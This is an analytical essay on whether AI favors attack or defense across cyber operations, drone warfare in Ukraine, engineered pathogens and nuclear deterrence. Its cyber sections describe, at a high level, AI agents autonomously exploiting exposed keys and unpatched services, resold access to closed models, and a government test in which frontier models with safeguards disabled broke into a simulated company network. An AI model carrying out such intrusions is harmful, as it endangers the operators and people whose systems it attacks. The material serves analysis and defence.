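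The cost of running the best models can favor attackers. Older automated security tools needed little computing power, so a company could use them everywhere. The most capable AI needs a lot, especially when it runs for a long time. If a thorough search of one system costs $10,000, a company with 1,000 systems must spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker can pick one and spend $10,000.

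Withers also expects AI to carry out whole attacks without people. Sophisticated attacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which has made them hard to coordinate with a military campaign. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected them to be decisive. If AI could do the planning and other work quickly, an attacker might be able to launch a cyberattack when its army needed one.

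His last reason is that AI is unreliable, and mistakes harm defenders more than attackers. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a similar argument in September 2026, which Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon began with a maxim he credited to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

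An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an AI agent can try thousands of variations and keep the one that succeeds. A defender gets no such clear signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defenses worked or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, because they work on live systems. An attacker's agent can try again after a failed attack, but a defender's agent that installs a faulty patch might disconnect all the remote staff, causing the kind of disruption an attacker would want. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders can't yet automate as freely as attackers.

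His argument is strongest for defenders who must act on a running network and weaker for programmers checking unreleased code, who can test a patch and discard it if it fails.

Fully automated attacks also predate today's AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that in 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread from network to network by itself and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. But WannaCry depended on one exploit, so a single patch could stop it. AI agents can switch methods when one fails, so a defender who has closed one route may still be vulnerable through another.

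### The case for defenders

The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems under attack, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Defenders can change a network, put sensors in it and decide what counts as normal behavior, whereas an intruder has to learn all this from outside. The NCSC adds that defenders will lose the advantage if they don't invest in using it.

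Software companies can also check their code before release, which Anthropic says some Glasswing partners already do. Nobody then has to install a patch for the flaws these checks remove.

The defenders' other great advantage is that one repair can protect everyone who uses a program. If a million companies use the same program, its maker can search it for flaws once for all of them. A $10,000 search then costs one cent per company, which reverses Withers's arithmetic. An attacker who found the same flaw would lose every target that installed the update.

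This advantage applies only to shared code. No software maker can fix a password an employee published by accident or a database a company left open to the internet. Each organization has to find and correct such mistakes itself, so Withers's arithmetic still holds for them. This suggests that AI will strengthen the defense of widely used software but also strengthen attacks on badly run networks, and the evidence from 2026 mostly fits this.

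### How many flaws defenders found and fixed

Project Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so the figure doesn't show how much security improved.

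Mozilla reported that while testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla writes the code, decides when to release it and sends updates directly to users. But the 271 fixes don't show how close Firefox is to saturation, because nobody knows how many flaws are left.

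Progress was slower in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and published figures for each stage.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate of what it had found | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that group that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
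| Checked flaws that were both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws the model identified were real, but people agreed with it that the flaw was serious in only 62 percent of cases. Maintainers had patched 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6 percent, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

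These percentages probably understate how well maintainers can cope. Most had received their reports only recently and were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, and some patches appear without any announcement. Companies working on their own code went faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. This supports Slayton's view that organization matters as much as technology, since the companies fixed far more flaws with the weaker model than volunteers did with reports from the stronger one.

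Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) is more suspicious of the low patch numbers, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details that would explain them. The post also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Outside tests partly support Anthropic. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated multistep attacks used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the security company XBOW called it a significant advance over every existing model at attacking websites. But those tests measure the ability to attack, and even Anthropic says that public models can find large numbers of flaws. Mythos Preview's lead may have been larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them. If so, defenders without access to it lost less than the publicity suggested.

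Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. In October 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month, and large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, according to Martin. These numbers don't show how many users installed the patches, and an organization that used to test ten patches a month may fall behind when it gets a hundred. The Record reported that the NCSC had warned of such a "patch wave".

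### What attackers did

Google tracks the zero days that attackers exploit before a patch is available. It counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These counts are a rough baseline from before Mythos Preview. Google can count only detected attacks, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Attackers have since used AI against unknown flaws. According to The Next Web, Google disclosed in May 2026 that a criminal group had found one with the help of an AI model and planned to use it against many victims. Google's researchers foiled the plan by discovering the flaw themselves. In November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a zero day in MONAI Label, a program for labeling medical images, that AI agents had exploited to take control of machines, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label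 Zero-Day* (2026). Two incidents are too few to show how common such attacks are.

The broader rise in attacks came later than the rise in patching. On September 22, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of patching. In early November, experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation. On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

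The two observations are compatible because the attacks did not depend on the newly discovered flaws. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new. For example, attackers got in through access keys that programmers had left in public code, or through services that required no password. They used agentic frameworks, software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and attack on their own, usually with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, but they were also noisy, so they were easy to detect. The NCSC thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

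The agency gave no number for the rise. Some of these attacks may also have replaced ones that the same criminals would have carried out without AI, so the total number of attacks may have grown by less than the number of AI-assisted ones.

Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by AI agents in November, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targets operated critical infrastructure, and attackers got into two of these without causing major disruption. Four out of five is not a reliable success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organization that blocked an attack may never have noticed it. Italian officials described larger campaigns, in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours.

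The tools are spreading. In December, researchers found 8,427 control consoles for ARTEX, the framework that worries the NCSC most, exposed on the internet. About 90 percent had first appeared after GitHub, the code-sharing site, removed the program, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). A console is an installed copy, not an attack, and some owners may be testing their own defenses. Still, the removal didn't stop people from getting the program.

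These incidents suggest that many actors now have the resources for both attack and defense. Most of the victims lacked protections that were within their means even without AI. So far, the attacks are better evidence of neglected defenses than of what a leader in AI could do to a follower that takes security seriously.

### What the best models can do to a better-defended network

AISI ran a test in late 2026 that comes closer to that situation. Its simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional research company that follows many recommended security practices. In earlier simulations the testers had planted a route for the attacker to find, but this time they planted none. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its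 completed runs, for $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. All three models came out between July and November 2026, so a lead of a few months was enough to go from no successes to success in every completed run.

However, the network had no security team monitoring it and was smaller than most company networks. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC believes the newest models could probably break into some British companies, but that defenders would be likely to detect them. Detection helps only if someone responds before the attacker achieves its goal.

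The low cost weakens Withers's argument about expensive AI. At $168 a run, a company with a network of this size could have the model attack it every week for less than $9,000 a year, then fix the weaknesses it found. But the company would need access to the model with its safeguards switched off, as the testers had. A follower cut off from the leading country's best models could not do the same.

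AISI's results suggest that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and the NCSC expects them to reach a comparable level of hacking ability during 2027. Until then, a follower cannot fully rehearse attacks of this kind that the leader can already run. It can still follow the NCSC's advice to take systems off the internet where possible, patch the rest within hours and watch closely for intruders. This requires an organization that can act that fast, but not the newest AI.

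## Does AI favor attack or defense on the battlefield?

The best evidence so far comes from Ukraine, where drones, some partly guided by AI, have made it very hard to take ground. Drones have also made it easier to hit refineries, factories and other targets that can't move. The offense-defense balance therefore depends on whether an attacker wants to seize territory or destroy industry.

### How a prepared defense works

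An army preparing to defend a front spreads small groups of soldiers through trenches, cellars and woods, so that one shell can kill only a few of them. Mines and obstacles hold attackers up within range of the defender's artillery. If the attackers break in somewhere, the troops in front can give up ground to gain time while reserves from farther back close the gap.

To break through, the attacker has to concentrate its troops, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, and the concentration is an ideal target.

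AI could help both attackers and defenders. Software that searches camera and radar data can find hidden defenders, but also attackers who are gathering. One operator might control a swarm of cheap drones that comes together only in the last minutes before an attack. Faster decisions could help attackers get through a gap before reserves arrive, or help defenders get reserves there sooner. Automated factories could let either side replace more of the weapons it loses.

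### The limits of intelligence and speed

Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even AI that matches people at most tasks would give its owner real but limited gains against a capable opponent. One reason is that opponents make themselves unpredictable. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to mine, even a perfect planner will choose the mined road half the time.

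Weisiger uses the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if the Allies had noticed sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have surrounded the advancing army. A brilliant AI might have found the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed. Weisiger also expects new military AI to have blind spots that opponents will look for and exploit.

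Choosing which road to mine by coin toss protects the defender only if the attacker can't see where the mines are. Weisiger grants that constant surveillance could make the battlefield almost transparent and that swarms could overwhelm local defenses, which might make breakthroughs possible again. In *Hyperwar*, Paul Scharre describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, beyond which people can't keep up with the tactics of machines. If officers had to approve every move, a defender could then lose a position before those officers understood the attack.

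Weisiger replies that opponents adapt. They jam drones, hang nets and target whatever gives the other side its advantage. In a war between well-armed opponents, no system survives for long, so the leading side's advantage depends on how fast it can build replacements for its best weapons.

This argument is persuasive for opponents of fairly similar ability. Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between armies that use it well and armies that don't, so a follower that is far behind can take little reassurance from the argument. It also assumes that limits on production slow the leader, and those limits would loosen if AI builds the robot factories that Aschenbrenner predicts.

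### Numbers and hiding places

In a RAND study, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine how AI might affect four competitions in warfare: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus cyber defense. They expect AI to favor quantity, which matters for a leader whose advantage is the quality of its weapons.

The argument uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of 300 jets against 950 simpler drones, with each jet nine times as lethal as a drone.

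- Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 left at the end. Having three times as many aircraft offsets a ninefold disadvantage in quality, and the RAND researchers think ninefold is about the largest quality advantage anyone could have against a sophisticated opponent. They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 jet costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At that ratio, the 950 drones cost as much as 202 J-20s, so the winning side could also have spent less.

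The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at the enemy throughout the battle. If only 100 drones can get within range at once, most of the benefit of having 950 disappears.

If the model is roughly right, a follower with mediocre AI and many factories could hold off a leader with better drones. But the leader would gain as much from using AI to triple its drone production as from making each drone nine times as lethal. Leading in AI doesn't guarantee leading in production. Small military drones grew out of a hobby market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, and American-made drones cost far more. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as an example to identify eight bottlenecks to the US military's adoption of AI.

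The RAND researchers also doubt that AI will make the battlefield transparent. They describe "fog of war machines", software that plans deception on a large scale. It could direct hundreds of decoys, generate false radio traffic and schedule real troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. An earlier article in War on the Rocks suggested planting signs of fakery in genuine messages, so that an enemy's AI can't learn to tell real messages from fake ones.

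The researchers add that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers limited protection, because an approximate answer can be good enough to aim a drone. A decoy also has to fool the drone that inspects it, and some drones can already tell decoys from real vehicles by shape, surface texture and heat.

The researchers also don't expect one brilliant AI general to run a whole war from headquarters, because units at the front have information that headquarters lacks, and enemy jamming can keep them from sending it.

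### What drones did to movement in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones watch a "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometers wide along the front and attack anything that moves in it, according to *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a study of the war up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. By some estimates, drones cause more than 90 percent of Russian casualties. A Ukrainian officer told NPR (*Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, 2026) that one group needed four hours to walk a kilometer because it had to hide whenever it heard a drone. Darkness doesn't hide soldiers, because the drones carry thermal cameras.

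Ukraine holds many stretches of the front with fewer than ten soldiers per mile. They stay underground in groups of two to four and mostly report Russian movements to drone operators farther back. This is an extreme version of the dispersed defense, with drones supplying the firepower.

CSIS measured how far the front moved in the main offensives.

| Offensive | Distance | Average advance per day |
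|---|---|---|
| Opening phases of the war, 2022 | n/a | 3,000 to more than 7,000 m |
| Russia to Pokrovsk, February 2024 to January 2026 | 50 km | 70 m |
| Russia toward Kostiantynivka, August 2025 to June 2026 | 16 km | 50 m |
| Russia toward Sloviansk, December 2025 to June 2026 | 15 km | 90 m |
| Ukraine near Oleksandrivka, January to June 2026 | 12 km | 90 m |

The recent offensives are about as slow as the Battle of the Somme in 1916. Ukraine's attack was no faster than Russia's, which suggests that the defender's advantage doesn't come only from Russian incompetence.

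Russia has since done worse. In October 2026 it took about 140 square kilometers and lost 167, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded that month, or about 390 for each square kilometer taken. In November Russia gained a net of just under 20 square kilometers, while Ukraine's count of Russian casualties rose to 68,104, according to *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026). Ukraine has an interest in reporting high Russian casualties, but the evidence that the front is moving slowly doesn't depend on its counts.

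Drones are only part of the explanation, because minefields, layered fortifications and artillery also slow attackers. CSIS also blames poor Russian training and tactics, and notes that Russia lost much of its access to Starlink satellite internet in early 2026. It is even harder to separate the effect of AI from that of cheap drones with human pilots.

### Countermeasures and their cost

Russia and Ukraine have both hung nets over roads near the front. Soldiers travel on foot or by bicycle because drones spot vehicles easily, and Ukraine sends ground robots to deliver ammunition and collect the wounded. A specialized Russian unit, Rubikon, hunts Ukrainian drone operators.

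Both sides also jam the radio and satellite signals that drones depend on, and AI has helped attacking drones get past the jamming. Ukraine's Hornet uses onboard AI to recognize a target and steer itself in the last phase of its flight, so it doesn't need a satellite connection that Russia could jam. Ukraine also uses AI to find and destroy incoming Russian drones.

In mid-2026 a Hornet drone cost about $6,000 and could fly up to 150 kilometers. The US Army's 2025 budget priced a PAC-3, the interceptor missile that Ukraine relies on against ballistic missiles, at about $4 million, the price of more than 600 Hornets. No army could keep using PAC-3s against drones this cheap. Interceptor drones can make defense much cheaper. If one costs $3,000 and hits half the time, stopping a Hornet costs $6,000 on average, the same as the Hornet itself. The cost of defense therefore depends heavily on whether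 the defender has had time to develop a cheap countermeasure.

### How Ukraine broke through

Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi is the best recent evidence that attackers can still succeed. Between March and October 2026, an outnumbered Ukrainian corps drove two Russian armies away from the town of Lyman and back across a river, as Axe (2026) recounts in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*. The operation reversed 18 months of Russian gains in the area. Revishvili (2026) concludes in *Operation Vivaldi* that armies can still maneuver if they plan carefully and keep their plans secret.

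In the Vivaldi counteroffensive, the Ukrainians dealt with Russia's drones first. Zoria (2026) reports in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* that Ukrainian armored vehicles then reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. Zoria adds that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, saw this as a sign that Ukraine had won the local drone contest. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers. But soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground, as Axe (2026) stresses in *Armored assaults aren't dead*. Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive* that they advanced about a kilometer at a time.

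The gains were small. Axe puts them at 88 square kilometers (34 square miles), while RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Quiet Counteroffensive* (2026) gives 277. Russia holds about 118,000 square kilometers of Ukraine, more than 400 times the larger figure.

Still, Vivaldi suggests that a drone-based defense is strong only while the defender's drones keep flying. If so, a follower's safety depends more on the two sides' relative strength than on owning a certain number of drones. A leader with much better AI might clear the follower's drones from the sky over a long stretch of front and then send in its armor. One operation between armies with similar technology can't show how large a lead that would take.

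### Taking ground and hitting targets

Unlike troops, a refinery can't disperse, take cover or retreat. Ukraine has used drones and missiles to hit targets in Moscow and St. Petersburg, and an air base more than 6,000 kilometers from Kyiv. CSIS found that Ukraine's strikes have reduced Russia's refining capacity, caused gasoline shortages and largely knocked the Russian navy out of the war. Russia also hits Ukrainian cities, taking advantage of Ukraine's shortage of interceptors. It was stepping up these attacks in early December 2026, with three daytime strikes in a row, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026).

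The evidence that attackers have the advantage against fixed targets is weaker than the evidence that defenders have it on the ground, because a list of successful strikes leaves out how many drones the defender shot down and what each side spent. Still, the strikes show that both the stronger and the weaker country can keep hitting targets far behind the front, even though neither can move the front very far.

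The kill zone hardly matters to a leader that only wants to destroy, because its missiles and drones can fly over the zone. A leader that wants to conquer has to bring troops through it and then keep supplying them with fuel, food and ammunition. Destruction is also a poor substitute for conquest if the opponent doesn't give in. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russia has turned to missile attacks on cities to force Ukraine to capitulate (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses*, 2026), but Ukraine has not capitulated.

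But a leader could use the first kind of attack to prepare the second. A defense built on drones uses them up quickly, and the factories that make replacements are fixed targets. If the leader destroyed factories faster than the defender could rebuild them, the defender would eventually run short of drones at the front, and the leader's troops could cross the kill zone. Ukraine's strikes have not done this to Russia, which NPR expects to make more than 7 million drones in 2026. A follower facing a stronger attacker could spread its production among many small workshops, or buy drones from allies whose factories the leader is unwilling to bomb.

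## If almost anyone can attack, does power spread or centralize?

When attacking is easy and defending is hard, power spreads at first, because small groups can hurt states they could never defeat. But everyone then has a reason to want potential attackers watched and restricted, which only a very powerful actor can do. A weapon available to almost anyone could therefore end up concentrating power.

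Suppose ten governments can make a weapon that kills a million people, and nobody can block it. Each government fears retaliation, so each has only a 0.1 percent chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is about 1 percent a year. If the weapon becomes so cheap that 10,000 groups can make it, and each has the same 0.1 percent chance of using it, at least one attack a year is almost certain. The chance per group might well be higher, because retaliation doesn't deter people who expect to stay anonymous or are willing to die.

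A government that can neither block nor deter attacks has to keep people from getting the weapon. It might inspect laboratories, control materials and limit who can use advanced AI. These controls have to cover nearly everyone, because a group that can't work in one country can move to another. A country that refuses inspections therefore endangers all the others, and somebody has to be strong enough to make it accept them. States could share the enforcement through a treaty, but the strongest would still do most of it.

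### Why biological defense is slow

Engineered pathogens are the usual example of such a weapon. A pathogen spreads by itself, so it can do harm far out of proportion to the attacker's resources.

Before defenders can respond, somebody has to notice the outbreak. People can carry an infection for days or weeks before they feel ill, and the first cases may look like an ordinary disease. Scientists then have to identify the pathogen, design a vaccine and test it. Factories have to make the doses, health workers have to deliver them, and people have to agree to take them.

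Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020 and designed the first vaccines within days. Regulators in Europe and North America moved at record speed but didn't approve those vaccines until December. Newer manufacturing could shorten part of this delay. Makers of mRNA vaccines can switch to a new disease by changing only the RNA sequence, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that attackers can no longer predict how long an attack will stay effective as a result. But the same article calls detection and deployment the harder problems. Using AI to design a vaccine in an hour would save only a few days, so AI would help more by finding outbreaks sooner or shortening trials.

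If cases double every five days, they multiply by 64 in 30 days. Detecting the outbreak a month earlier would mean starting the response with 1/64 as many people infected.

### Which side biology favors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a 2025 RAND paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, which suggests that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report describes the overall balance between offensive and defensive AI as uncertain. Turner (2025) summarizes the RAND paper in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

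Aveggio and colleagues find four advantages for attackers. Pathogens spread faster than defenders can produce vaccines, and attacking costs less than defending. Attackers can choose one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and any engineered variants. Attackers can fail many times, but a single failure by defenders could be catastrophic. Defenders' one advantage is better access to money, equipment and open science, since attackers have to work in secret.

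These are good reasons to worry, but they don't measure the balance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000 and a vaccine against it more than $1 billion. That is a ratio of 10,000 to one, but the two costs aren't directly comparable. An attacker who has developed a virus must still carry out a successful attack, and $1 billion is only about 12 cents for each person a vaccine could protect. Rich countries can easily afford to develop the vaccine, but they may not get it in time.

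There is less evidence that almost anyone could carry out such an attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI so far helps mostly with digital work. In one study it reviews, novices using AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related computer tasks as novices with only the internet. But in a randomized trial with 153 people, AI did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they made modest progress on intermediate steps.

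That trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since. Some researchers also think their colleagues exaggerate how much hands-on skill matters, and laboratory robots may make it matter less. Still, the trial is a reason to doubt that almost anyone can do this yet.

### The case for a monopoly

The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that such weapons would require a monopoly over advanced AI. It assumes that advanced AI will make it possible to build cheap weapons that nobody can defend against, and that training such AI will keep getting cheaper. Deterrence would fail as more actors got the weapons, so somebody would have to stop the weapons from spreading early on, and would need a large enough strategic advantage to make everyone else comply. The author expects the American and Chinese governments to take on this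 role and to let other people use only restricted AI.

One weapon of this kind is enough for the argument to hold. A society that could stop every pandemic would still be in danger if AI made another cheap weapon possible. The essay's examples include mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Chan and colleagues report that scientists fear such organisms could evade immune systems.

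The author also claims that spending on defense has to grow exponentially as threats multiply, while spending on offense grows only linearly. The essay gives no evidence for this, and some defenses cover many threats at once. A filter that removes one airborne virus from a room will usually remove others too.

The author admits that a monopoly would put the rest of humanity at the mercy of a few people, but thinks most people would probably be all right. If AI makes goods extremely cheap, a handful of altruists among the rulers could support everybody with a tiny share of their wealth.

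A commenter replies that many people want power over others more than they want to help them. The commenter argues that common people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so cheap offensive weapons protect the majority from a powerful few. The warning about abuse is convincing, but pathogens are a poor remedy because a contagious disease would kill peasants too, whereas a peasant could aim a gun at the knight. The power to threaten would go to whoever was most willing to cause mass death, not to the majority.

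### Why restrictions wear out

Even a well-meaning monopolist might be unable to keep dangerous AI from spreading. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed capability. Controlling the frontier means tracking the few developers who can afford the largest computing clusters. But the ability to help a novice make a pathogen is a fixed capability, and reproducing it gets cheaper every year. If the first model with that ability cost $1 billion and the cost fell by three-quarters each year, building another would cost about $1 million after five years.

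Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs still need enriched uranium, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives this as the reason nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable. Even so, those controls have taken decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

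Supporters of a monopoly see falling costs as a reason to act early, while there are few developers to control. But acting early only postpones the problem unless the monopolist also suppresses research on more efficient AI or keeps extending its controls to smaller and smaller computers.

Controls on physical materials may last longer and intrude less. Chan and colleagues identify DNA synthesis, which turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, as a critical control point. Companies that sell DNA can check their orders and customers without anyone monitoring every user of AI. This control is weakening too, because more laboratories are getting their own synthesis machines and AI-designed sequences are becoming harder to screen.

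Such checks need broad cooperation, but not a single ruler. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their governments could coordinate against such misuse.

### Preparing before the capability spreads

Toner's alternative is to prepare during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a frontier model gaining a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. Defenders then know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can stockpile masks, expand disease monitoring, tighten DNA screening and develop drugs that work against many viruses. Toner supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the release of open models, but not attempts to restrict access forever. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that societies must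 adapt because controlling AI gets harder as more developers can build it.

Broad defenses can give a country the kind of threshold Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. If each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, an outbreak grows. If masks and cleaner indoor air cut transmission by 70 percent, each person infects 0.75 others and the outbreak shrinks, no matter who released the pathogen or how good their AI was. But a more contagious pathogen could put the threshold out of reach. If each person would otherwise infect ten others, defenders would need to cut transmission by more than 90 percent.

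Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the buffer is short. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. If the lag is under a year, open-weight models of similar general ability had arrived by mid-2026. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so the buffer for that level of AI has probably ended.

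A year is enough time to fill warehouses with masks if a government has already decided to buy them, but not to improve the ventilation in most of a country's buildings. Governments therefore have to start preparing before a frontier model has the capability, based on forecasts that may turn out to be wrong.

The United States has been slow to prepare. CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that the technologies for strong biological defense were largely available, but nobody had combined them into a layered system. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) adds that the country has badly underinvested in the technology needed to evaluate AI's biological risks.

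A terrorist who downloads a capable model still has to do difficult laboratory work, which gives defenders extra time, though nobody knows how long that will last. Toner doesn't promise that preparation will succeed, and she is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years. Her strategy also depends on the leader in AI, because followers can't make good use of their time to prepare unless somebody tells them what the newest models can do.

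### Why the middle can be worse than either extreme

Some people might accept centralized power to end constant insecurity. Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study a related trade-off in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. In their model, two states fare worst when neither offense nor defense has a large advantage. The states are equally rich, and they can't consume what they spend on arms. If they stay at peace, both pay for arms forever. If they fight, the winner takes everything and never needs arms again.

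The attacker's chance of winning is *mA*/(*mA* + *D*), where *A* and *D* are the attacker's and defender's arms and *m* is the advantage of offense. At the usual 3:1 ratio in favor of defense, *m* is 1/3, and an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance. A war consists of one or more operations, each with a 1/(*m* + 1) chance of ending in stalemate, in which case another follows.

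| Offensive advantage (*m*) | Attacker's chance with equal arms | Gain from 10% more arms | Average number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.8 points | 11 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.4 points | 2 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |

When *m* is very low, states can keep the peace while spending little on arms. As *m* rises, each state has to spend more to stay safe, until no amount it can afford is enough and the states go to war.

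War costs less when *m* is very high than when it is near 1. When *m* is near 1, extra arms have the most effect on who wins, so both states spend heavily and the war may drag on. When *m* is 10, striking first matters much more than having a few extra weapons, so the states spend less and the war ends sooner. As attack gets easier, the two states' combined welfare therefore falls and then partly recovers, so the curve is U-shaped. Combined welfare doesn't show how unevenly the two states fare, since one of them has lost everything.

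Bressler and colleagues give Japan as an example. Its warlords fought for more than a century, partly because castles were hard to capture. In the late 1500s, siege cannon and permanent armies helped three successive leaders unite the country, and a long peace followed.

They don't conclude that conquering the whole world would be good, and they warn that a bad regime is harder to remove once it controls more territory. Oceans and mountains favor defenders, and a nuclear war could harm the winner more than victory would benefit it. In that case, nobody in the model attacks, however easy it is to win.

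The model fits engineered pathogens poorly. In the model, the winner can disarm because it has eliminated its only rival. A government that defeated every other state would still face a threat from anyone able to make a pathogen, including its own citizens. It would have to keep paying to watch and restrict them, and they would have to live under those restrictions indefinitely.

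## Why did nuclear weapons equalize power, and could AI undo that?

Nuclear weapons have protected weaker states that own them because nobody can stop a large nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States can't attack Russia without risking its own cities. An AI leader that could remove that risk would have far more power over its rivals.

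### How a small arsenal can offset a large one

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Robert Jervis argued that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war if both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive a first attack and retaliate. Suppose a large country has 5,000 warheads and a small one has 100, of which 20 would survive a first attack. If the large country attacks, it may lose 20 cities. Building another 5,000 warheads gains it nothing unless they can destroy those 20. The small country's safety depends on having enough surviving warheads to deter an attack, not on the ratio between the arsenals.

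The political scientist Kenneth Waltz concluded that "force comparisons are irrelevant" when no state can be confident of disarming another (quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*). He thought this applied to conventional forces too, because a state can't safely use a large army against a nuclear power.

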